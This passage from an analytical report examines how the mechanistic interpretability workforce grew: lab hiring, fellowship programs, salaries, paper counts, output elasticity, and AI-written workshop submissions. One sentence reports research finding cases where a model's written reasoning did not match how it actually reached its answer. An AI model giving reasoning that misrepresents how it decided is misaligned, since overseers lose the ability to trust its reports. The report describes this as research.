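
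Most of these recipients, however, were already researchers. Rumbelow had a doctorate and several publications on interpretability when she applied. Bau, Wattenberg and Viégas already led academic research. The LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn their work on steering language models into academic papers, but they had already finished the main research and published it on a forum. MATS described the best of the applicants it rejected that winter as quite talented.

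The number of people who wanted to do the work also did not fall when money was short. The LTFF had more applications to evaluate each month after FTX collapsed than before, and MATS filled slightly more places after it lowered its stipend. If grants had been the main source of interest in safety research, applications should have fallen with funding.

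## Whom did frontier labs and start-ups hire for interpretability, and from where?

Frontier labs mostly hired people who were already skilled in other fields. Anthropic built its interpretability team from scientists and software engineers who had changed fields, and it wanted more engineers as its experiments grew. But Google DeepMind preferred people who had already done interpretability research on language models. By 2025, employers across AI safety had the most trouble hiring senior people who could supervise newcomers.

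### Physicists, biologists and an astronomer

In July 2023, Chris Olah was recruiting for Anthropic's team. He was looking for people with deep experience in science or engineering who had made a serious attempt at mechanistic interpretability, for example by replicating a published result. Most of his team had come from careers in other fields. One member had left astronomy about a year earlier, and another had paused a doctorate to join full time.

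One version of Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, written after May 2023, had similar requirements. Applicants needed a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability. A year later, Anthropic listed the team's backgrounds as neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualisation and software engineering, but didn't say how many people came from each.

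At least one recruit to Anthropic's interpretability team came from philanthropically funded independent research, as Zhang of the Long-Term Future Fund believed. The fund had supported Hoagy Cunningham's work on sparse autoencoders, and by April 2024 Cunningham was in the byline of the team's research update.

The team hired ten people in 2023, so unless several of them had left by April 2024, most of its 17 members that month had been there for less than a year and a half.

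### Why bigger models meant hiring engineers

Anthropic's early interpretability papers needed little engineering because the models were tiny. By May 2024 the team had applied sparse autoencoders to a commercial model several orders of magnitude larger than the one in its October 2023 paper. In June 2024 Anthropic explained how this affected its hiring, using data shuffling as its main example.

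A sparse autoencoder learns from recordings of a model's internal activity. Researchers have to shuffle the recordings first, or the autoencoder may learn patterns that come only from their order. At first, the data fit on one graphics processor and shuffling was trivial. By the time of the October 2023 paper, the dataset held 100 billion recordings of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes in total. The team had split the shuffling among many machines, but each machine had to read the whole dataset to collect its share, which took hours at first and later days.

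The solution was to shuffle in several passes. Each machine takes a slice of the data, shuffles it and deals it into 100 files. The first files from all the machines together contain the first hundredth of the final order, the second files contain the second hundredth, and so on. Each hundredth still needs shuffling, but that is a much smaller job, and the team can repeat the process until the pieces fit in one machine's memory. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes, *p* passes can shuffle

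100 GB × 100^(*p* − 1)

Two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for 1,000 terabytes, so the team's 100 terabytes would need three.

The team adapted the method from a blog post, and none of this was new science. A good engineer could solve the problem without knowing any interpretability, but until someone did, the scientists had to wait days for each dataset. Showing people what each feature responds to was a similar problem, because the team had to search 100 million tokens for the best examples of millions of features.

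Anthropic therefore wanted generalists who could build data pipelines, run machine learning experiments and make better use of graphics processors. Its post was a recruitment appeal, so the company had a reason to make engineering sound important, but the shuffling problem is specific enough to be convincing. Team members often switched between research and engineering, and they built expensive infrastructure only for ideas that had already shown some success.

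### What Anthropic's advertisements asked for

By April 2024, Anthropic's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* described superposition as having become "primarily an engineering challenge". The requirements changed in later versions. The dates below are when each version was online, so the wording may be somewhat older.

| Version | Main experience wanted | Research experience wanted | Salary |
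|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, after May 2023 | Scientific research in any field | Some interpretability work | No figure |
| April 2024 | Significant software engineering | None listed, but an interest in learning | $280,000–$520,000 |
| January 2026 | At least 5 to 10 years of building software | Some work on empirical AI research | $315,000–$560,000 |
| April 2026 | At least 5 to 10 years of building software | None required | $315,000–$560,000 |

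Employers became more explicit about wanting engineering experience, but did not consistently ask for research experience. In the January 2026 version of its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* posting, Anthropic still wanted people who had contributed to AI research projects. Three months later, it told applicants that they needed no research experience, because the skills were similar to those for building and running any large language model. Training the team's autoencoders had come to resemble training a language model, with jobs spread over thousands of chips.

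By April 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability in safety audits of its most capable models, so the team also had deadlines, and the company wanted engineers who could make the tools reliable. In August 2026 it was recruiting infrastructure engineers to help turn research code into dependable audit pipelines. The demand for engineers that appeared in 2023 and 2024 had therefore lasted at least two years.

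These salaries were far higher than the field's grants. Even without any shares in the company, the bottom of the 2024 range was three and a half times the $80,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund gave Logan Smith. The salaries also help explain who got the jobs, because a company that pays this much for someone with a decade of software experience is competing with other technology companies for staff, and a newcomer fresh from a five-week course isn't the obvious candidate.

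The advertisements are better evidence of what Anthropic required than of what was holding the research back. In 2024 it told engineers that few things could speed up the work more than great infrastructure. In Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability*, it said almost exactly the same about great managers.

### Google DeepMind and Google's other teams

People also moved between labs. Neel Nanda, for example, was a core contributor to Anthropic's induction heads paper in 2022, received a grant for independent research and went on to lead the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He still led it in May 2026, according to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's profile for applicants to his stream.

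Before August 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for people to join Applied Interpretability, a new subteam that would use models' internals to make Google's products safer. It would start with one new employee and Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's. The new employee would formally report to Nanda, but Conmy would run the subteam day to day.

Google DeepMind's ideal candidate had experience in machine learning engineering and some hands-on experience of interpretability research on language models. This was more specialised than what Anthropic required of engineers, probably because a team of two has little time to teach anyone. Google DeepMind expected the work to be about half new research and half applying existing methods. It warned applicants that they would have much less autonomy than in a typical doctorate, and that people with strong, idiosyncratic ideas about what to research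 should probably look elsewhere. Some of the work would be tedious engineering on Google's very large systems.

Three MATS fellows supervised by Conmy and Nanda found new cases in which a model's written reasoning did not match how it reached its answer. This was one of the projects the subteam wanted to build on. Supervising fellows gave the team extra research and an extended period to assess people it might want to hire.

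Google also recruited interpretability researchers outside Nanda's team. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Interpretability of LLMs*, online in July 2025, was for a team in Seattle that studied how to control language models. By May 2026, Google was also advertising *Research Scientist, Mechanistic Interpretability, Special Projects*, a role in its Google Tech and Society division, outside Google DeepMind. The stated focus was the basic science of mechanistic interpretability, and Google expected the successful applicant to test features and circuits, publish papers and write code for experiments on large computer clusters. An estimate based only on Nanda's group would therefore miss some of Google's interpretability hiring, but these advertisements don't give team sizes or show how many people Google hired.

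### OpenAI after Superalignment, and Amodei's call

OpenAI is the hardest of the three labs to follow. It had lost Olah and several colleagues to Anthropic by 2021. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and interpretability was part of the plan. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike moved to Anthropic.

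In June 2024, OpenAI published further interpretability work, which applied sparse autoencoders to GPT-4. Sutskever and Leike were both co-authors, so the work is better evidence about the old team than about later hiring. There seems to be no public count of Superalignment's interpretability researchers, or of how many stayed.

In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had some interpretability efforts and strongly encouraged them to put more resources into the subject. He thought interpretability would probably become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but that extremely powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. More researchers might make interpretability reliable sooner. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems in models by 2027.

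Anthropic planned to use interpretability to win customers, especially in industries where companies have to explain their decisions, and Amodei told competitors who disliked that prospect to invest in interpretability themselves. He also encouraged academics and independent researchers to join the field, because much of the work needs little computing power. He thought neuroscientists especially should consider it, since collecting data from an artificial network is much easier than from a brain.

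Amodei stood to benefit from a larger field because it would give Anthropic more people to hire, and his essay mentions the company's open positions. It is unclear whether the essay changed anyone's plans. Google advertised interpretability jobs that summer and the following year, but Nanda's team existed long before the essay, and none of the advertisements links a new post to Amodei's appeal. His invitation to neuroscientists fits the research jobs better than the engineering ones, since Anthropic's engineering advertisements asked for years of software experience by January 2026.

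### Start-ups and the UK government

Some of the senior people at Goodfire and Transluce, the two largest start-ups on McAleese's interpretability list, came from existing groups. Tom McGrath, a Goodfire co-founder, had worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, came from the University of California, Berkeley.

Some hires moved experienced researchers between organizations without enlarging the field. Lee Sharkey, for example, worked at Conjecture, left to help found Apollo Research, and joined Goodfire in 2025.

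The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, recruited from the same pool. Two of Nanda's former fellows led research teams there by August 2025. This suggests that the institute valued people with this training, but Nanda didn't say whether the teams worked on interpretability.

### How many lab researchers came through Nanda's stream?

By Nanda's count, seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at frontier labs in August 2025. Their share of the labs' interpretability researchers is uncertain because most figures for team size are estimates.

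Anthropic's team had perhaps 25 to 40 people in 2025. If between a tenth and a half of McAleese's 45 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked on interpretability, they add about 5 to 23 people, for a total of 30 to 63 at the three labs. Nanda's seven would then be between

7/63 ≈ 11% and 7/30 ≈ 23%

of the total (own estimate). A firmer ceiling comes from counting only people who were almost certainly there. Anthropic's 18 in mid-2024, plus Nanda and Conmy at Google DeepMind, make 20. Unless Anthropic's team had shrunk by 2025, the seven were at most 35 per cent.

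The stream's share of new jobs was higher, because it could not have supplied people hired before it began. The three labs had about ten interpretability researchers at the end of 2022, so they added roughly 20 to 53 by 2025. The seven from the stream make up 13 to 35 per cent of that increase. Their share of new hires would be lower if the labs also replaced people who left.

The calculation assumes that Nanda was counting only these three labs, which may be wrong. It also omits fellows from other MATS streams, so the program as a whole probably supplied more people. A proper calculation would need the previous employer or university of everyone these labs hired, which nobody has published. The percentages also don't show how many of the seven would have got lab jobs anyway.

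Nanda's part-time mentoring stream probably trained at least a tenth of the interpretability researchers at the largest labs. Most of the researchers there must have come by other routes. Nanda had worked with about 60 fellows by May 2026, but there is no newer count of how many work at frontier labs.

### The shortage of people who could lead others

MATS has asked employers twice what kinds of people they need. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues (yams is an online pseudonym) held 31 interviews with senior researchers, leaders of organisations, funders and others in early 2024. They divided researchers into three types:

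- **Iterators** run experiments quickly and use the results to choose the next one.
- **Connectors** develop new ideas that link theory with experiments.
- **Amplifiers** understand the research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

Safety teams at frontier labs most wanted experienced iterators, who run experiments, because they had a long list of experiments and too few people to run them. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, since their founders usually had plenty of ideas. Those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted amplifiers, such as managers, and the need became strong at around 20. If interpretability organisations followed this pattern, Goodfire and Transluce would have been looking for managers by 2025, while smaller ones such as Timaeus and Simplex still needed people to run experiments.

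A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, commenting on the study, disagreed with its ranking for labs. Managers were the team's top hiring priority at the time because it expected a lack of management to limit its growth. The role was hard to fill because it required research or engineering experience, management skill, and enthusiasm for the team's agenda. The commenter also thought the study undervalued research engineers, without whom the May 2024 paper would have been impossible.

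A MATS researcher replied that the two views were compatible, because each new manager makes room for five to ten more staff. An employer can therefore need managers most urgently and still need far more iterators. By that estimate, the two managers Anthropic wanted in June 2024 would have let its team of 18 add 10 to 20 people.

The study is biased towards what existing organisations want, so people who might start a new organisation or line of research would rank low. One reader compared asking these organisations how many connectors they need with asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The interviews were also anonymous and covered all of technical AI safety, so there is no separate result for interpretability.

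MATS conducted another 23 interviews in late 2025, and by then the main finding was a shortage of senior people. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money could not hire all the promising candidates. They hired people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. Job interviews, credentials and even publications mattered less.

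This helps explain why fellowships mattered so much for hiring. A mentor who has watched someone do research for three months knows things about them that an interview can't reveal. Some employers thought even three months was too short to tell whether someone could work independently or did well only under close supervision. Others would have preferred four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Relying on mentors' knowledge of candidates may give little chance to capable researchers whom nobody in the field knows. MATS benefits from the conclusion that fellowships are valuable, but the employers' reasons are plausible on their own.

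Frontier labs often gave the job of building safety methods into products to engineers they already employed. Those engineers knew the company's systems and understood how reducing harmful answers can make a model worse at something else. AI tools were raising the hiring standard further, because experienced engineers noticed badly designed generated code, while junior ones often accepted it. Employers expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments.

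About 18 months after the first study, Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that he still considered amplifiers the obvious gap to fill. In January 2026, the careers organization 80,000 Hours was encouraging project managers and executive coaches to become research managers, since the job often doesn't require being a great researcher. It also saw a need for people who had managed teams of more than 30.

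Anthropic's interpretability team seems to have eased this problem sooner than the rest of the field. Anthropic was still advertising for interpretability managers in November 2024, but by January 2026 it had no openings for them and was still adding engineers and scientists. It may have found managers elsewhere or promoted its own researchers. It had also begun to train newcomers through a fellows program, which produced a new type of sparse autoencoder included in Anthropic's June 2026 interpretability updates. The company therefore no longer depended entirely on outside programs to find and test new researchers.

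## How much did added researchers speed up published output?

Published output grew about as fast as the workforce, and possibly faster. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of new interpretability papers per year rose about eightfold, while the number of full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability rose roughly sixfold, by the estimates given earlier. The new researchers don't account for all of the growth in papers, because open models, software tools and academic interest were growing at the same time. Papers by MATS fellows, which are the easiest to trace to a training program, probably make up less than a tenth of the increase.

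### How many papers came out each year?

The most useful yearly count is in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field posted on the forum LessWrong. The count comes from a search of arXiv, where most machine learning researchers post papers before peer review, for titles and abstracts that mention mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders or probing. For *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of mostly peer-reviewed publications, for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability".

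A third measure is the number of submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at a major machine learning conference in 2024 and 2025. This measure needs no search terms, because researchers decide for themselves that their work belongs. The workshop's program chairs published the number of submissions (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*). For comparison, Khanbayov and Kurban counted every main-track paper that five large AI conferences accepted (2026, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*).

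| What it counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth over the years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability papers on arXiv | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 | 8.1 times |
| "Mechanistic interpretability" in Web of Science | 3 | 9 | 23 | No figure | 7.7 times |
| Workshop submissions | Not held | Not held | 143 | 320 | 2.2 times |
| AI safety papers of all kinds on arXiv | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 | 8.9 times |
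| Accepted papers at five AI conferences | 8,733 | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | 2.3 times |

Interpretability grew much faster than AI research as a whole, but slightly more slowly than AI safety research. In the arXiv series, annual output rose by 576 papers from 2022 to 2025, and 400 of that increase came between 2024 and 2025.

All of these counts are approximate. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* first included "interpretability" on its own as a search term, which matched so many general machine learning papers that dropping it cut the total severalfold. The paper presents the shape of the curve as reliable, but not the individual numbers. The final version applies the same search to every year, which makes the years easier to compare, but the field's vocabulary changed over that period. Few people used sparse autoencoders to study language models before late 2023, so the term gave papers from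 2025 an extra way to match the search that papers from 2022 mostly lacked.

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka had trouble finding the field's papers through database searches. Many relevant papers never use the word "mechanistic", and a lot of the field's work is on blogs and forums that databases don't cover. A loose search also returns irrelevant papers, such as ones about brain tumours, because biologists, physicists and medical researchers write about mechanistic explanations too. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that the phrase returned 24 papers in total in April 2025, but their yearly numbers add up to 35.

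A broader search returns a larger share of irrelevant papers. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of interpretability in language research, started with 14,676 papers from keyword searches. A language model discarded about six in seven of them as irrelevant, leaving 2,009.

Workshop submissions are probably the cleanest measure of interest in mechanistic interpretability, but the workshop started too late to cover the whole period, and the count includes rejected papers. Submissions grew at an annualised rate of roughly 77 per cent between the first two editions, which were about 17 months apart. The arXiv count grew by 156 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Either many people were posting papers to arXiv without submitting them to the workshop, or the keyword search was picking up more and more work from outside the community.

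All of the counts probably miss much of the work of the largest team, Anthropic's, which publishes many of its papers and updates on the company's website. Its growth from about seven people to at least 18 may therefore have added little to the arXiv count, even though its papers were among the most influential in the field.

### Papers against people

The usual way to compare the two kinds of growth is an output elasticity, the percentage change in output that goes with a one per cent change in the number of researchers. Over several years, the formula is

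*E* = ln(*P*₂₀₂₅ / *P*₂₀₂₂) / ln(*L*₂₀₂₅ / *L*₂₀₂₂)

where *P* is the number of papers and *L* the number of researchers. If *E* is 1, papers grew in proportion to people. Below 1, each researcher is associated with fewer papers than before, and above 1 with more.

With the arXiv count and the middle of the narrow headcount range (22.5 full-time jobs in late 2022 and 135 in 2025), the elasticity is

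ln(657/81) / ln(135/22.5) = 2.09 / 1.79 ≈ 1.2

The headcount ranges are wide, though, and the paper count is open to two sensible objections. People counted at the end of 2022 published most of their next work in 2023, so the 2023 total of 125 may be a better starting point. Researchers throughout AI were also publishing more, so one could count only interpretability's growth relative to the five conferences. The table below shows how much each choice changes the result (own estimates).

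| Growth in full-time jobs | All growth in papers since 2022 | Growth since 2023 | Growth relative to the five conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 170 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 22.5 to 135 (midpoints) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 30 to 100 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A reasonable estimate for the elasticity of published papers with respect to headcount is about 1, though anything from 0.5 to 1.7 is possible. The right-hand column, which adjusts for conference growth, is deliberately conservative. Conferences grew partly because AI had more researchers, so the adjustment removes some of the effect of added researchers from the paper count but not from the headcount.

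Under the broad definition of an interpretability researcher, the headcount ranges are too wide to give a useful estimate of elasticity. They allow for 200 people in both years, in which case the formula divides by zero. At the other extreme, growth from 50 to 500 people gives an elasticity of 0.9.

Even the narrow result is doubtful, because the formula divides the output of one group by the size of another. In 2025 there were 657 papers and perhaps 135 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, or almost five papers per job. Most papers have several authors, so the people in those jobs can't have written all of them. Many must have come from doctoral students, academics and engineers whom the narrow headcount leaves out.

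The same problem is more obvious in AI safety as a whole. McAleese's counts of technical safety researchers roughly doubled, from 277 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, while safety papers on arXiv rose almost ninefold. That is an elasticity of 2.8, so doubling the number of researchers would have multiplied their papers by seven. It is much more likely that people McAleese never counted started writing safety papers, or that researchers began to describe existing work as safety.

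### What else was growing

The elasticity would not be a causal estimate even with a perfect headcount, because several other changes made papers easier to write in the same years that the new researchers arrived.

Researchers no longer had to do some of the hardest preparatory work. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its open language models, so a student could study features without first training an autoencoder. Software and tutorials also improved. When MATS asked fellows from its 2024 extension phase which resources had helped them, those in interpretability usually mentioned Nanda's training period and tools such as TransformerLens. An extra researcher could therefore get more done in 2025 than in 2022, and under the formula that difference is counted as an effect of headcount.

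AI tools also helped. Arditi and colleagues think chat assistants were useful in 2023 and 2024 mainly for discussing ideas and editing drafts. Coding agents that write and run experiments came later. So much of the growth in papers was in 2025 that even a modest effect from these tools would matter.

Relabelling also raises the count. When a linguist who has studied the internals of language models since 2018 first puts "mechanistic interpretability" in an abstract, the count goes up by one, although the amount of research may not have changed. The same may happen on a larger scale when industry adopts a method. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 43 papers on training models with human feedback in 2022 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the technique becoming standard practice and no longer being a safety subject.

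Papers also drew more researchers into the field. An exciting result attracts newcomers, who write more papers, so it is hard to say whether the growth in researchers or in papers came first.

The best way to isolate the effect of training would be to compare people who barely got into a program with people who barely missed out. Nanda's online phase in late 2023 would suit this, because all 30 people did the same two-week sprint and he took ten of them. A researcher could look up what the 30 published over the next two years, focusing on those near the cut-off. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would be slightly contaminated, at least in later cohorts, because Nanda helped some of the people he turned down finish their papers.

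### Papers per fellow

The programs' own figures provide a second way to approach the question, from individual researchers upwards. At the turn of 2026, MATS said that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, or

150 / 446 ≈ 0.34 papers per fellow

in all subjects. This is a low estimate in one respect. The 98 fellows of summer 2025 had finished their main program only a few months earlier, and if none of their papers was in the total, the other 348 fellows had written 0.43 each. In another respect it is generous, since "co-authored" covers a fellow who led a project and a fellow who was eighth on the author list. MATS doesn't say whether it includes work that fellows did after they left.

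Nanda's figures are higher. In August 2025, he said he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, or 0.6 papers per person. He also listed 15 papers at top conferences, or 0.3 per person, and noted that many of the 30 were too recent to have finished peer review.

A ratio of 0.6 papers per fellow and his other claim, that almost all of his recent fellows have published at least one conference paper as joint first author, can both be true because his fellows work in pairs. If eight fellows form four pairs and each pair writes one paper, all eight have a paper but the ratio is only 0.5. The share of fellows with a paper is the better measure of how many learned to publish, while the ratio is more useful for estimating how much the literature grew.

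ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists 46 publications, including 17 in the main tracks of the three largest machine learning conferences between 2023 and July 2025. Nanda led one of those 17 himself, and his team at Google DeepMind wrote at least one other, so the figure of 15 supervised conference papers is about right.

Duplicate entries can easily inflate such totals. The 46 publications on the same list are 38 distinct works (own count), because eight works appear twice under the same or almost the same title. These are usually a workshop paper followed by a conference paper a few months later, though one work appears twice at workshops with slightly different author lists. The number of distinct works may be 36, since two further pairs have different titles but nearly the same authors and subject.

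Adding up the output of several programs can also count a co-authored paper more than once. SAEBench, a 2025 set of tests for sparse autoencoders, has 15 authors. They include Nanda and Conmy of Google DeepMind and Can Rager, who attended ARENA and MATS, so all three organisations could list it as a success. Dividing the credit equally would give each author one-fifteenth of a paper.

Selection affects both ratios, but it affects Nanda's more than the overall MATS ratio because he chooses people after watching them do research. Many of them would probably have published something wherever they went.

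### What fellows finished in the 2024 extension

Most MATS fellows don't finish a paper in the ten weeks of the main program. Almost everyone who stayed for the extension from April to July 2024 told MATS that they had only just built up momentum by March. The deadlines for a major conference and the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop fell a week apart in late May, during the extension, and influenced many fellows' plans.

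MATS reports that about 75 per cent of the 36 extension fellows published their research in some form. That includes blog posts and code as well as papers, so it is not comparable with papers per fellow. MATS also gives a figure of 57 per cent for peer-reviewed work, but defines it in two ways. In the summary of its retrospective, it is the share of those who published who got into a conference, which would be about 43 per cent of all extension fellows. Later in the retrospective, it is the share of the whole cohort who published a peer-reviewed paper.

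The first version is probably right. Only 18 fellows took part in the follow-up about five months later, and no whole number out of 18 rounds to 57 per cent, but 8 out of 14 does. Fourteen out of 18 is 78 per cent, close to the reported 75. This is a guess, because MATS may have looked up publications separately. If it did rely on those 18 fellows, between 39 and 89 per cent of all 36 could have published something, depending on how many of the other 18 did.

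Under either definition, between 15 and 21 extension fellows had a peer-reviewed paper by the end of 2024. That is a quarter to a third of the 63 people who began the program in January, if nobody who skipped the extension published one. At the end of the main program, mentors had thought that 77 per cent of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper at a top conference. Peer review is slow, so more of the fellows may have published later.

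Publishing also didn't guarantee a research job. Five months after the extension, 11 of the 18 fellows in the follow-up were working full time on AI safety, and three had no job. Many fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of one who had succeeded. Some of a training program's output therefore comes from people who may leave the field before they write a second paper.

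### What would have been written anyway

Some fellows would have written papers without MATS. When Rocket and colleagues surveyed the winter 2023–24 fellows, 24 per cent said they would otherwise have done alignment research alone and 13 per cent said they would have done it with a mentor. Eight people were in the second group, including four undergraduates and three graduate students, so most of them could have worked with someone at their university.

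The two groups together make up 37 per cent. The retrospective describes the question once as single-choice and once as allowing several answers. If fellows could choose both kinds of research, the groups may overlap, and the true share could be as low as 24 per cent. The survey also covers one winter, and some of the others might have found another way into research. One fellow would have gone to the Astra Fellowship, another research program in Berkeley.

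Mentoring also left mentors less time for other work. Of the mentors who responded, 74 per cent said it took time away from projects they were pursuing outside MATS, and 26 per cent said they would have spent some of the time on projects they otherwise had no time for. A mentor who gave up one hour a week counts the same as one who gave up 20, so these figures don't measure how much time mentors lost.

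Fellows estimated that they averaged three hours of contact a week with their mentor. For the 28 interpretability fellows, that would be 840 hours over ten weeks, or a little under half a working year, shared between all their mentors. This total is too high where several fellows attended the same meeting and too low because it leaves out selection and the reading of drafts. Mentors often said that the program had advanced their own projects, so not all of the time was lost to research. Some would also have mentored elsewhere that winter, in which case MATS drew them from another program and did not reduce published output.

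For one cohort, the number of papers the program added is roughly

net papers = *N* × *p* × (1 − *a*) − *m*

where *N* is the number of fellows, *p* is papers per fellow, *a* is the share of those papers that would have appeared anyway, and *m* is the number of papers the mentors would have written in the time they gave up.

The favourable case uses Nanda's 0.6 papers per fellow. It assumes that people who would have had another mentor would have written all of their papers anyway, those who would have worked alone would have written half, and the rest none. Mentors lose 74 per cent of the 840 hours. The unfavourable case uses the MATS average of 0.34. It assumes that everyone who would have done research anyway would have written the same papers, and that half of the others would have written theirs through some other route. Mentors lose twice as many hours during the main program, plus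 three hours a week for each of about 16 fellows in the extension. Both cases assume that a mentor writes two papers in a working year of 2,000 hours, which is a guess.

| Winter 2023–24, 28 interpretability fellows (own estimates) | Unfavourable | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Papers by fellows | 9.5 | 16.8 |
| Share that would have appeared anyway | 69% | 25% |
| Extra papers by fellows | 3.0 | 12.6 |
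| Papers that mentors did not write | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| **Net papers** | **0.6** | **12.0** |

The cohort may have added a dozen papers or almost none. The difference depends mostly on how many of the fellows' papers would have appeared anyway, which a comparison with rejected applicants would measure. Mentors' lost time matters less, but if most of the papers would have appeared anyway, it cancels most of the remaining gain.

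The three MATS cohorts from winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25 had about 75 interpretability fellows. At the same rates, they would have added between 1 and 32 papers. Most of those papers would have appeared between 2023 and 2025, when the arXiv count rose by 532, from 125 to 657. MATS would account for at most about 6 per cent of that increase. Without any deductions, 75 fellows at 0.6 papers each would have added 45 papers, or about 8 per cent.

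This calculation leaves out what fellows do after the program. A fellow who stays in the field for ten years will write far more after the program than during it, and may supervise others, but those later papers will have many other causes, including the employer who pays the fellow's salary. The calculation also values all papers equally, though one good paper by an experienced mentor may be worth several by beginners, or the reverse.

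### More people, and more people with the same idea

A field can publish twice as many papers without having twice as many new ideas. Economists have a standard way of expressing this, which Charles Jones introduced in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In his model, the number of new ideas in a year is

Δ*A* = *δL^λA^φ*

where *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of existing ideas and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is usually below 1 because some researchers duplicate one another's work. With *λ* = 1, a sixfold increase in researchers would produce six times as many new ideas. With *λ* = 0.75 it would produce 3.8 times as many, and with *λ* = 0.5 only 2.4 times.

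The other exponent, *φ*, describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if they help, as TransformerLens and open autoencoders did, and negative if the easy discoveries come first and later ones are harder. The elasticity of about 1 calculated above combines this effect with the effect of adding researchers. If better tools caused part of the growth in papers, extra people alone must have contributed less.

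The number of papers can grow in proportion to the number of researchers while the number of new ideas grows more slowly. For example, Anthropic and Cunningham's group of independent researchers both published sparse autoencoder papers in 2023. These count as two papers, but in Jones's model they are closer to one new idea. The second paper is still useful, because two groups finding the same thing is good evidence that it is real.

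Estimating *λ* for interpretability requires counting ideas without duplicates, and there is no agreed way to do that.

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers in a year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well known. New papers become less likely to join the most cited ones, and the list of most cited papers changes less from year to year. They argue that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on familiar work, so new ideas that don't fit it are less likely to be noticed.

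The effect Chu and Evans found probably did not apply to interpretability before 2026. It is strongest in subjects with many thousands of papers a year, and interpretability had 657 in 2025, few enough for a dedicated researcher to skim all the abstracts. But interpretability researchers also compete for attention in machine learning as a whole, where five conferences alone accepted 19,800 papers that year. The finding is also a correlation, so it is more useful as a warning about what further growth might do than as evidence of what had already happened.

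### Is a paper a unit of progress?

Paper counts are a poor measure of progress if progress means being able to explain and predict what a model does. A paper that introduces a method and a later one that finds it doesn't work add two to the count, although researchers may end up less confident than they were before the first. Nanda's publication list includes proposals for new kinds of sparse autoencoder and a study called *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Negative results can be very valuable, but the total rises whether a field is building on its results or correcting them.

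Citations are the usual alternative to counting papers. MATS reports more than 7,400 citations for its fellows' 150 or so papers, an average of 49 each, and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. The other 113 or so have at most 37 each, or about 4,200 in total, so the top quarter of the papers must have at least 43 per cent of the citations and probably has far more. If a few papers have most of the influence, adding average papers does little, and what matters most for a program is whether it produces one of those few.

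A field's growth can inflate its citation counts. *From Insights to Actions* (2024), a study of interpretability's influence on language research, refers to earlier work that found most of the papers researchers cite are less than five years old. With eight times as many new papers citing mainly recent work, the average interpretability paper could collect more citations without being any better.

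A more direct test would be whether people can do things with interpretability that they couldn't in 2022. Anthropic's use of it in safety audits by 2026 is one example. The figures above capture that work poorly, because most of the people involved work at a company that publishes much of its research on its own website.

### AI agents and the 2026 figures

From 2026, the number of researchers becomes a weaker guide to how much research they can do. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have automated parts of interpretability work. Submissions to the workshop also rose from 320 to 801 in the seven months to its July 2026 edition.

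Arditi and colleagues found that single-author papers rose from 9 per cent of submissions in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2026. Their number grew from about 13 to roughly 200, which accounted for more than a quarter of the total increase in submissions. One person was first author of six papers. The chairs ran every submission through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, and found more such text in single-author papers than average. Pangram analyses only the wording, so its results don't show whether an AI agent also ran the experiments.

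Over 90 per cent of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged as machine-written. Among the weakest submissions, the chairs read some abstracts three times without understanding the claims, and they rejected 59 papers before review. Reviewers also used AI. Heavily AI-generated papers scored an average of 3.82 in reviews that the detector classed as machine-written and 3.08 in human reviews, so peer review is becoming a less reliable filter.

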